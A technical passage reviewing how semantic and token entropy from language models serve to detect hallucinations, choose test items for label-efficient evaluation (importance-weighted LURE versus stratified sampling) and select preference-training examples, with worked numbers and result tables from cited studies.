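*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) shows a mistake of this kind. Asked when a broadcaster's digital service was launched, Llama 2 Chat 70B gave the year in some answers and the full date in others. The answers were all compatible, but the strict two-way test treated them as different, so the question received a high score. Whether a year and a date count as the same answer depends on what the team wants to know, so no general-purpose test can settle it.

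Extra detail causes a similar problem. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model for the capital of Australia. Nearly all the answers named Canberra, but several added invented facts about its region or history. No two of these embellished answers implied each other, and the semantic entropy reached its maximum. Pishehvar and colleagues solved this by extracting a short final answer from each reply before grouping the answers.

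They also found that putting each answer in a "Question: … Answer: …" template made the inference model miss matches between nearly identical answers. Kuhn and colleagues had also attached the question and used a version of the same model, DeBERTa-large, but did not report this problem. The effects of such details are hard to predict, so a team should read the answer groups for a few dozen questions before scoring the whole pool.

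The last step can also go wrong. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues give for sampled answers averages $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups with equal weight. For the Paris example this gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20 nats, although the entropy over two meanings cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Aichberger and colleagues point out that this average would be valid only if the groups were random draws, and that each group should be weighted by its probability. That weighting gives the correct 0.33 nats, and it also predicted errors better in their tests.

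Sampling temperature also affects the result. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) finds that optimising the temperature for a Qwen model separates right from wrong answers better than the usual fixed values of 0.5 or 1.0. Grading an answer from the most probable group instead of a separately generated one also helps. The team can't do this in evaluation, because it has to grade whatever the target model answered.

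Whole paragraphs need a further step. If a model writes someone's biography twice, it may begin with the family one time and the career the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This gives one score per claim, so a team that wants one score per item still has to combine them.

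### Comparisons with token-based scores

Early results favoured semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues tested base models from the OPT family, and with the largest, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83% on TriviaQA and 77% on CoQA, clearly better than sequence entropy with or without length normalisation. Much of the information came from how many different meanings the model produced. On TriviaQA, ten answers fell into an average of 1.9 groups by meaning when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong, and counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 79%. On CoQA, counting alone gave only 66%.

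Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which answered five sets of questions in full sentences. The average AUROC was 79.0% for semantic entropy and 69.1% for length-normalised sequence entropy. In one example, the chat model said in three different ways that refineries belong to the industrial sector of construction. Semantic entropy was correctly low, but the ordinary entropy was high enough to flag the answer as an error.

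Neither study included token-averaged entropy, but Shi and colleagues did. On HotpotQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 75% with one Qwen model and 83% with the other, three to four points better than token-averaged entropy. On StrategyQA, its AUROC was 69%, three points better than token-averaged entropy but level with sequence entropy. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so the final answers have little variation in wording for semantic entropy to remove.

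Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate more closely what grouping contributes in *Mapping from Meaning*. They took 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, a tuned model. AUROC rose from 77.4% with ordinary entropy to 80.1% with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and from 54.4% to 61.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. They treated the model as a black box, so they presumably calculated ordinary entropy from the frequencies of distinct answers. If so, the two scores differ only in the grouping.

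The largest advantage for semantic entropy comes from Pishehvar and colleagues, who tested Gemma 3 1B on 250 school-level math word problems. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 64.7% for the average log-probability of the tokens in one solution. Ranking the problems by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution gave 64.9%, so the token score did no better than a crude measure of difficulty.

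Wording explains only part of this gap. Semantic entropy also used ten solutions, which show directly how often the model reaches the same result, while the token score used one. With three solutions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 79%. Pishehvar and colleagues also tested artificially generated sums, where semantic entropy reached 83% and 87% in two runs. A formula based on the number of digits and operations reached 84% and 83% on these sums without running a model. A high AUROC may therefore mean only that the score reflects how hard the questions look.

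A token-based score did better in one recent study, *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. The token score, TopK, combines the average entropy of the most likely tokens with the variation in confidence among ten answers, or 20 for the cheques. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The middle column is for a score based on how similar the answers are to one another, without grouping them.

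| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 50.7% | 53.8% | 72.1% |
| Ambiguous questions | 62.3% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| Financial summaries | 49.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| HotpotQA | 62.4% | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 48.1% | 54.9% | 74.5% |
| Long regulatory documents | 62.0% | 62.0% | 68.5% |
| Handwritten cheques | 50.0% | 77.4% | 81.2% |

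TopK did better than semantic entropy on all seven sets, although the two were almost level on the ambiguous questions, and the regulatory document set had only 30 questions. Semantic entropy failed because the answers often fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that the model got wrong, depending on the set.

The grouping method probably produced some of these single groups. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than testing whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group this way. For the financial summaries and the cheques, graded similarity separated right from wrong answers much better than semantic entropy did, so the samples contained useful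 differences that the grouping discarded.

That explanation doesn't work for the reading comprehension, finance and law questions, where graded similarity did little better than chance while TopK had an AUROC above 70%. When a model gives much the same answer every time, its token probabilities can still indicate some uncertainty. They don't always do so. Between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers in single groups had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer. Answers that are identical and wrong need a different kind of correction.

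These results are weaker evidence about token-averaged entropy than they seem. GPT-5.4's interface returned the probability of only one candidate per token, so TopK could not use the full distribution. TopK also drew on ten or more answers, while token-averaged entropy normally uses one.

### How much wording matters in tuned models

Tuned models vary their wording less than base models do, so paraphrasing might inflate their entropy much less. No published study appears to have split a tuned model's entropy into the parts due to meaning and wording. Liu and colleagues support their claim about paraphrase by citing Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues, and do not measure the effect in their own models.

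Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, come nearest to directly measuring how token entropy relates to differences in meaning. They took 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks, including mathematics and story writing, from base and tuned versions of three models. For each prompt, they measured the entropy per token and the average distance between the answers' embeddings. After controlling for length and task, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in entropy raised the log-odds of this distance by 0.69 in base models and 2.01 in tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty about tokens into differences in meaning more efficiently.

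If this is right, less of a tuned model's entropy comes from wording, but a steeper slope doesn't establish that. Tuned models have a narrower range of entropies, so a similar range of distances would make the slope steeper by itself. The tuned models' answers were also more alike than the base models' answers at the average entropy, and the steeper slope widens this difference at lower entropies, where most of the tuned models' results lie. The same small amount of entropy would then produce less difference in meaning in a tuned model than in a base model, which could mean that more of it comes from wording. Embedding distance also depends partly on wording, and a model can write two different stories without being unsure of anything.

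Another approach is to remove the effect of wording from token probabilities and test whether they then separate right answers from wrong ones better. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) merges tokens with similar meanings and uses their combined probability. Across six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, this raised the separation score over that of the unmerged token probability by three to six points on Natural Questions, but by only one or two points on TriviaQA. Wording therefore seems to have a modest effect on short factual answers, although merging tokens can't account for answers that put the same words in a different order.

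The ten-point gap that Farquhar and colleagues found is the best evidence that the effect can be larger when tuned models answer in sentences. It measures the effect only indirectly, because the two scores also treat length differently.

A team can estimate how much wording affects the order of questions for its own model. For about 50 questions from the pool, the team samples ten answers each at a temperature of 1 and computes both sequence entropy and semantic entropy. Sequence entropy minus semantic entropy is the wording term. Wording has little effect on the order if this term is similar for all the questions, and a large effect if it varies as much as semantic entropy does. Estimates from ten answers are noisy, which exaggerates the variation, so it helps to repeat the sampling for some questions to see how much of it is chance.

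The problem disappears when the model replies with a single letter, or when a program reduces each reply to a letter or number before the team computes the entropy. Liu and colleagues reduced replies this way on all four of their benchmarks, and they note that semantic entropy then becomes the ordinary entropy of the answers' frequencies. But their token-averaged entropy covered everything the model wrote, so the wording before the final answer could still affect it, and a multiple-choice format prevents this only if the score excludes that text.

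Grouping answers by meaning does not correct overconfidence. If a model's answers are ten different phrasings of "Sydney", their semantic entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers this way and found that many tuned models were still overconfident.

### Rewording the question

Variation in the wording of the question is a separate problem. Cox and colleagues give the example "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and the rephrasing "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Suppose a model always answers "Campbell-Bannerman" to the first version and "Asquith" to the second. Its semantic entropy is zero for each version, but pooling equal numbers of answers to both gives 0.69 nats. A score based on only one version of the question cannot detect this inconsistency.

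Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They took six answers to each of two phrasings of every question and measured how much of the variation in the answers' embeddings lay between the phrasings. If phrasing had no effect, this share would be about 17% by chance. On TriviaQA it was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, and on Natural Questions it was 26% and 32%. Both models were therefore sensitive to phrasing, the chat model more so, but the difference between them was smaller than the gap between either model and chance.

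The difference mattered more for ranking. Cox and colleagues used the total variation in the embeddings as the uncertainty score and compared 12 answers to one phrasing with two answers to each of six phrasings. For the chat model, using six phrasings raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% on TriviaQA and from 68.1% to 73.1% on Natural Questions. For the base model, it changed AUROC by less than one point. The base model had the higher AUROC throughout, which suggests that tuning made the ranking worse and that varying the question partly corrected this.

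Paraphrasing the question also improves semantic entropy. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 80.1% with 12 answers to one phrasing to 83.1% with three answers to each of four phrasings. Both setups use 12 answers, so the only extra work is writing the paraphrases. The team should check a sample of these by hand, because a paraphrase that changes the question will produce disagreement even when the model is certain of both answers.

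## Using entropy to choose test items for evaluating a model

A team that labels questions to evaluate a model can draw them with unequal probabilities and correct for this afterwards. It draws question $i$ from a pool of $N$ with probability $q(i)$, then divides that question's loss $\ell_i$ by $N q(i)$. The result is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool, as long as every probability is above zero. The choice of probabilities then affects only how much the estimate varies between draws.

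With ideal probabilities, the estimate wouldn't vary at all. Suppose three questions have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5, which average 1. Drawing in proportion to loss gives them probabilities of 1/30, 4/30 and 25/30. Each loss divided by three times its probability is then 1, the same as the average, so a single label would be enough. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where the selection rule had access to the true losses.

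In practice the team has to predict the target model's log losses, and it can use a surrogate model's entropy to do this if the surrogate's probabilities are about right.

Many teams want an error rate instead, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For this loss, Kossen and colleagues derive a different score, one minus the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's answer, and entropy is only a proxy for that score.

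### How rarely drawn questions get large weights

A team that draws many questions without replacement needs a slightly more complicated correction. LURE multiplies the loss of the $m$-th question drawn, $i_m$, by a weight $v_m$. The weight depends on $r_m$, the probability of drawing that question divided by the probability it would have in a uniform draw:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{r_m} - 1\right)$$

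At that point $N-m+1$ questions remain, so a uniform draw would choose each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$. If the team uses that probability, $r_m$ is 1, so the term in brackets is zero and the weight is 1. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, the weights for the first draw are:

| Probability of the question drawn | Weight | Effect of a wrong answer on the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five times uniform | 0.28 | +0.28 points |
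| Uniform | 1 | +1 point |
| A fifth of uniform | 4.6 | +4.6 points |
| A tenth of uniform | 9.1 | +9.1 points |
| A hundredth of uniform | 90 | +90 points |

Large weights cause trouble when the surrogate is confident about a question that the target gets wrong, though they are harmless when the loss is zero. Suppose the pool's average entropy is 0.5 nats, and on some yes-or-no questions the surrogate puts 0.999 on one answer. Their entropy is 0.008 nats, so the team draws each of them at about 1/63 of the uniform rate. If the target gets 30 of these questions wrong, they add three percentage points to its true error rate, but the chance that any of the 30 will be among the 100 labels is only about 5%. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but it is typically about three points too low in the 95% of runs that miss all 30 questions, and it jumps by about 60 points in the other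 5%.

Giving every question a minimum probability of selection limits the damage. Kossen and colleagues set the minimum at a fifth of the probability under uniform sampling, and Berrada and colleagues set it at a tenth. The minimum also keeps the estimate unbiased, because a question with a score of zero would otherwise never be selected.

The problem with weights is worse for error rates than the ideal case suggests. Drawing in proportion to expected loss is best only when the actual loss will be close to the expected one, and a question with a 1% chance of being wrong has a loss of either 0 or 1. If question $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being wrong, and $R$ is the average of these probabilities, the variance of a single weighted draw is

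$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q(i)} - R^2$$

The first term equals $R$ under both uniform sampling and sampling in exact proportion to $p_i$. Proportional sampling would therefore be no better than uniform sampling, even if the team knew every question's chance of error exactly. The variance is smallest when the team samples in proportion to the square root of $p_i$.

Suppose a pool of yes-or-no questions is much larger than the labelling budget, and the target model has a 1% chance of error on 90% of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. The table compares sampling methods by relative MSE, which is a method's mean squared error divided by that of uniform sampling with the same number of labels.

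| Sampling in proportion to | Relative MSE |
|---|---|
| The exact chance of error | 100% |
| The square root of the chance of error | 40% |
| Entropy of a calibrated surrogate | 44% |
| Entropy of a surrogate that puts 0.9999 on the easy questions | about 1,100% |
| The same, with a minimum of a tenth of the uniform probability | about 170% |

All five scores rank the hard questions above the easy ones, so they would all get the same AUROC. Calibrated entropy does well because it falls slowly as confidence rises. An easy question here has about a twelfth of the entropy of a hard one, fairly close to the best ratio of one seventh. Overconfidence removes this advantage, and the usual minimum probability doesn't fully restore it.

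Kossen and colleagues did find that their score reduced the number of labels needed to estimate an image classifier's accuracy. However, they labelled up to half of a pool of 1,000 images, and the calculation above no longer applies in that setting. They also reported the median squared error over many runs, which can hide LURE's characteristic fault because very large errors in 5% of runs barely change a median.

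### Text classification, where it worked

Berrada and colleagues tested active testing on four tasks in which the model answers with a single label: judging the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and detecting hate speech. The targets were Llama 2 7B and 70B, and the surrogates were the same two models and Gemma 3 4B. They put 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it. They used log loss, computed from the rescaled probabilities of the label tokens.

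Choosing items by the cross-entropy between surrogate and target, with the two Llama surrogates, reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, across tasks, targets and budgets of up to 400 labels. Computing this cross-entropy requires running the target on the whole pool. Berrada and colleagues also tested the surrogate's entropy alone, with the 7B model as surrogate for the 70B model, and found that it chose good items too.

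Their other results include another test of entropy. When the surrogate and the target are the same model with the same examples in the prompt, their cross-entropy is the model's own entropy. The table gives the median squared error with 100 labels, relative to uniform sampling, for targets that also had examples in their prompts. It includes MMLU, which they tested separately as a harder task.

| Task | 7B target, 7B surrogate | 7B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 7B surrogate | 70B target, 70B surrogate |
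|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 63% | 30% | 62% | 49% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 68% | 87% | 178% |
| Subjectivity | 67% | 28% | 125% | 76% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 64% | 114% | 95% |
| MMLU | 86% | 43% | 123% | 110% |

For the 7B model, its own entropy (the first column) beat uniform sampling on every task, and a stronger surrogate did much better still. For the 70B model, half of the ten results were worse than uniform sampling. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, and probably less predictable ones, and a weak surrogate seems to be of little use for finding them.

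Berrada and colleagues traced the worst result, on film reviews, to wrong labels. Of the 10,000 reviews in the pool, 45 had a loss above 5 nats, meaning the 70B model gave the labelled answer a probability below 0.7%. Three-quarters of those 45 labels were wrong. Removing the 45 reviews reduced the problem. Removing all 136 reviews with a loss above 3 nats, two-thirds of which were mislabelled, solved it.

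A wrong label on an easy review affects the estimate in the same way as a confident mistake by the model. The surrogate's entropy is low, so the review is unlikely to be selected, but its loss is very large. At the minimum probability, a single review with a loss of 5 nats would add about 0.5 to an estimate based on 100 labels, when the true average loss was 0.18. The relative error also grew with the budget, from 112% at 50 labels to 343% at 400, which suggests that LURE was still missing many of these reviews while the uniform estimate steadily improved. The filter also removed some correctly labelled reviews on which the model had made confident mistakes, and an actual evaluation would have to keep them.

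A second failure had a different cause. When the 7B model guided the selection of subjectivity items for the 70B model, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the 70B model's actual losses, so selection was close to random. Correlations in the other cases ranged from 0.15 to 0.80 but did not reliably predict success. On film reviews for the 70B target, the 7B surrogate had a correlation of 0.22 and beat uniform sampling, while the 70B surrogate had a correlation of 0.29 and did far worse. A few dozen confident errors can ruin the estimate even if the correlation over thousands of items looks acceptable.

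A team that runs active testing once can't compare its estimate with the true value, so Berrada and colleagues suggest resampling the weighted losses to estimate the error of a single run. Their nominal 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time. The method resamples only examples the team has labelled, so it can't detect the model's confident mistakes on examples the run never drew.

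### From a label to a written answer

In text classification, the entropy of the first token is the entropy of the answer. Liu and colleagues wanted to evaluate models that write out their reasoning, where a program extracts the final answer for grading. They kept LURE but replaced first-token entropy with the surrogate's entropy averaged over all the tokens in the reply.

Unlike the entropy of a single label, token-averaged entropy doesn't estimate the expected loss. The sum of the token entropies, averaged over the model's replies, is the expected log loss for reproducing the exact text. Most of that text is not the answer, and dividing by length also changes the quantity. Suppose a surrogate can write a solution in many ways but always arrives at 42. It might average 0.3 nats per token, although its uncertainty about the answer is zero. On another question, it might average 0.05 nats per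 token because its solution is nearly fixed, yet give equal probability to two final numbers. Sampling in proportion to token-averaged entropy would draw the first question six times as often as the second. The score may still be correlated with difficulty, but the argument for using entropy with single labels doesn't apply to it.

Liu and colleagues tested token-averaged entropy and semantic entropy, both with LURE, on four benchmarks, using 100 labels and 3,000 repeated runs. The benchmarks were MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and MMBench, which combines images with text. Neither score beat uniform sampling on any of them, even on GPQA-Diamond, where the weights are less extreme because 100 labels cover about half of the 198 questions. On that benchmark, a question drawn first with a tenth of the uniform probability gets a weight of 5.5.

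### Dividing the pool into strata

Liu and colleagues then kept semantic entropy but changed how they used it. They divided the pool into strata, which are groups of questions with similar scores, and drew questions uniformly within each. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ questions and the average loss on its labelled questions is $\bar{\ell}_h$, the estimate for the pool is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \, \bar{\ell}_h$$

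This is unbiased for any grouping, however poor the entropy scores are, as long as every stratum gets at least one label.

The surrogate answered each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agreed had zero semantic entropy and formed one stratum. Liu and colleagues sorted the rest by entropy and divided them into four strata of equal size.

They also had to decide how many labels to give each stratum. The classical method is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as sampling in proportion to $N_h \sigma_h$, where $N_h$ is the stratum's size and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the loss within it. Large strata and strata with mixed results get more labels. If the model were right on every question in a stratum, one label would be enough to measure that stratum exactly.

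Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ in advance, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from how often the surrogate agreed with itself. For each question they took the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one, and averaged this share over the stratum to get $p_h$. The number of labels is then

$$m_h \propto N_h \left( \sqrt{p_h (1 - p_h)} + 0.75 \right)$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome with probability $p_h$. It can't exceed 0.5, so the expression in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding. An invented pool of 3,000 questions shows what the offset of 0.75 does to the allocation of 100 labels:

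| Stratum | Questions | Agreement $p_h$ | Labels in proportion to size | Labels with the 0.75 offset | Labels without an offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero entropy | 1,800 | 1.00 | 60 | 49 | 1 |
| Low | 300 | 0.90 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.80 | 10 | 13 | 24 |
| High | 300 | 0.65 | 10 | 13 | 28 |
| Highest | 300 | 0.50 | 10 | 14 | 29 |

Without an offset, a single label would represent 60% of the pool, and one wrong answer would raise the estimated error rate by 60 points. LURE carries the same risk, also because the surrogate can give the same answer every time to questions the target may get wrong. If the target got 8% of the zero-entropy questions wrong, the true standard deviation there would be 0.27, not zero, which is more than half the 0.5 for a stratum where it got half the questions wrong. The ideal allocation is therefore fairly even, and the offset brings the rule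 closer to it.

### How much the strata helped

Liu and colleagues compared allocation rules on MMLU-Redux using the same strata for every rule, with Qwen-3.5 2B as the surrogate and Qwen-3.5 9B as the target. The table gives each rule's relative MSE, averaged over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

| Allocation | Relative MSE |
|---|---|
| In proportion to stratum size | 91.4% |
| Equal numbers | 90.9% |
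| In proportion to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' rule | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the target's true results | 82.8% |

Dividing the pool into strata accounts for about half of the improvement, and the allocation rule accounts for the other half. The practical gain is modest. If 100 random labels give an error of about four percentage points, a relative MSE of 83.7% lowers it to about 3.7 points.

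The smaller differences are noise. At 100 labels, the practical rule gave 80.7% and the ideal allocation 85.7%, although the ideal one should have the lowest error. With 3,000 runs, each ratio has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, or a bit over one point for an average over five budgets. These errors are too large to show that five strata (83.7%) are better than three (85.8%) or eight (85.5%), or that an offset of 0.75 is better than 0.5 or 1, which were within 0.3 points of it. Offsets of 2 and 5, which make the allocation nearly proportional to stratum size, gave 86.2% and 87.6%. Liu and colleagues tested no offset below 0.5.

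They also calculated how many labels their method needs to match the accuracy of uniform sampling:

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

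It might be worth generating ten surrogate answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond to save eight expert labels. On MMBench, saving 12 labels takes more than 43,000 surrogate answers.

### Was the signal or the estimator at fault?

Liu and colleagues first blame token entropy, because of overconfidence and wording, and then blame LURE. Their experiments cover three of the four combinations needed to separate these explanations:

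| | LURE | Strata |
|---|---|---|
| Token-averaged entropy | No better than uniform sampling | Not tested |
| Semantic entropy | No better than uniform sampling | Better than uniform sampling |

In the first column, LURE still fails after the effect of wording is removed from the score, so wording can't be the whole explanation. This result doesn't show that token entropy is a good signal, because an estimator that makes poor use of its signal may fail with a good one or a bad one.

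The second row is the strongest evidence in the paper. The same semantic entropy values failed with LURE and succeeded with strata, so they must have contained useful information. But the two methods differ in their sampling probabilities as well as their formulas. LURE sampled in proportion to the entropy values, which were exactly zero for many questions, and Liu and colleagues mention no minimum probability. The strata kept the probabilities nearly equal. With probabilities that close to equal, LURE's weights would also have been close to equal, and it might have worked about as well. It is therefore safer to conclude that sampling in proportion to a surrogate's raw entropy fails than that LURE fails in general.

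The missing combination, token-averaged entropy with strata of equal size, would have been the most useful for judging token entropy. Such strata depend only on the order of the scores, so a narrow range of entropies would do no harm by itself. If the combination worked, it would show that overconfidence had distorted the values but not their order, while if it failed, the order would be wrong too, and wording would be a plausible reason.

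Liu and colleagues call the correlation between surrogate and target entropy moderate, without giving a figure. The ratios between entropies in their "narrow low-entropy band" matter more than the band's width. Scaling entropies of 0.01 to 0.02 nats up to 1 to 2 nats leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. If all the entropies lie between 0.20 and 0.22, sampling is nearly uniform, and LURE should do about as well as random choice. If they lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, the entropies are still low, but the weights can be huge and LURE could do far worse.

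The two scores may therefore have failed with LURE for different reasons. An average over hundreds of tokens could easily vary too little between questions to change the sampling much. Semantic entropy from ten answers varies too much, with many zeros next to much larger values. Liu and colleagues' sampling settings probably added to the number of zeros. They used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens, up to 80% of the probability, which makes ten identical answers more common even without overconfidence from tuning.

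*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does report a narrow band of scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 2's first-token confidence was always below 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.0008. Overconfidence would not produce such low scores. Averaging confidence over all the tokens of the answer spread the scores out, with a mean of 0.732 and a standard deviation of 0.076. A team therefore can't assume which version of a score will fall in a narrow band, or why.

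### Further evidence on weights and strata

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned each multiple-choice question into a statement based on the model's second most likely option, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probabilities of those two answers to sample questions for LURE. Plain entropy did worse than random choice on two of three question sets. Its error was 4.5 times as high on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and 1.6 times as high on school science questions. On medical exam questions, its error was 10% lower.

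Their best score had about 40% less error than random choice across the three sets. With $p$ for the probability of "true", it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln p - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln (1 - p)$$

They describe this as giving less weight to statements on which the model is deceptively confident, but as written the formula does the opposite. Its value is lowest, at 0.69, when the model is evenly split, and rises to 2.31 when $p$ is 0.99. The successful score therefore drew statements more often when the model was confident about them. Because the score never comes near zero, no statement has a tiny probability of being drawn, which fits the explanation based on weights. The evidence is thin, since each result is an average of only ten runs. The listed model identifier is also that of a base model, Llama 3 8B, so tuning may have had nothing to do with the failure of plain entropy.

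In the same study, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the estimator directly. They grouped questions by content, picked a group at random, and sampled within it by entropy. They then computed the error estimate both with LURE's weights and as a plain average. On PubMedQA the plain average had 69% less error, although it is biased. It also did better on the medical exam questions but worse on school science. LURE's weights remove the bias but add variance, so they don't always make the estimate more accurate.

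*AcTracer* groups the pool's questions by the target model's internal activations instead of by entropy. It gives more labels to groups whose results have varied most so far, and within each group it picks questions whose confidence scores match the spread of scores in the group. It had lower error than all five comparison methods in 26 of 32 settings, but none of those methods was plain random sampling. Because it chooses questions to match the confidence scores, its estimate may be biased. It also needs access to the target's activations, which commercial interfaces rarely provide.

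Even badly miscalibrated scores can form useful strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions by the confidence the model reported. Allocating 200 labels in proportion to stratum size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, compared with 2.41 for the ideal Neyman allocation and 4.56 for equal numbers per stratum. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points at GPT-5.5's accuracy of 80.5%, so proportional allocation cut the squared error by about a fifth. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few strata. In Liu and colleagues' experiment it was no worse than proportional allocation, probably because their strata were closer in size.

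Proportional strata are also harder to beat than random choice. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used scores from automatic judges to choose which answers people should check, for 19 systems that cite evidence for their answers. An active sampling method beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional strata for only four. Giving some strata more than their share of labels helped in some pools but increased the error in others, where human verdicts were mixed despite confident scores. They recommend starting with proportional strata and using a more elaborate method only if it does better. A team choosing between models should test that choice directly, because more accurate estimates for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

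## Using entropy to choose training examples

In active learning, each batch of labels changes the model used to choose the next batch. A team with a budget of 500 labels might label 100 questions at a time, retraining the model and rescoring the pool after each batch. To find out whether the entropy scores helped, the team trains a second copy of the model on 500 random questions and compares the two on a separate test set.

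This comparison uses neither LURE's weights nor strata, so the estimator can't cause a failure. A failure can still come from a bad signal or from a task where selection can't improve results much. The training method also matters.

### Sequence entropy in preference training

Muldrew and colleagues applied the loop to DPO. In each round they drew a few thousand prompts at random, had the current model write two replies to each, and selected 128 pairs. GPT-4 judged which reply in each pair was better, and they retrained the model from its original weights on all the pairs judged so far. They did this with two models, each with about 800 million parameters. A version of GPT-2 learned to finish film reviews on a positive note, and a Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts.

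They estimated each prompt's sequence entropy from eight sampled replies. They also tried a score called preference certainty. DPO implies a reward for each reply, based on how much more likely training has made it, and the score is the gap between the rewards of the two replies:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}, \qquad a(x) = \left| \hat{r}(x,y_1) - \hat{r}(x,y_2) \right|$$

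Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the current one and $\beta$ is a constant. The table gives average win rates over nine runs. A win means that GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to a reference. The reference was the original model's text for reviews and a human summary for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
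| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% |

Entropy alone did about as well as random choice. Preference certainty did better, although it is nearly the opposite of an uncertainty score, because it picks the pairs on which the model has the strongest preference. Some of those preferences are wrong, and DPO makes its largest corrections where the model is confidently wrong. Selecting for high entropy tends to miss these mistakes. Combining the two scores gave a small further gain on reviews but no consistent gain on summaries, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend preference certainty alone.

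They had justified using entropy by citing *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) as evidence that it is a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty. The paper gives that claim little support. Its main calibration result concerned base models with up to 52 billion parameters choosing among lettered options shown in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they would not expect good calibration without visible options, because a model can word the same answer in several ways. In the same paper, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very miscalibrated, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed this.

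Kadavath and colleagues tested sequence entropy, estimated from 200 answers per question and not divided by length. It partly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On programming problems, however, its AUROC fell as the models got larger, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. They concluded that it was not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer. A film review has even more good continuations than a program, so high entropy on a review prompt may mostly reflect how open-ended the prompt is.

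### Entropy selection with LoRA

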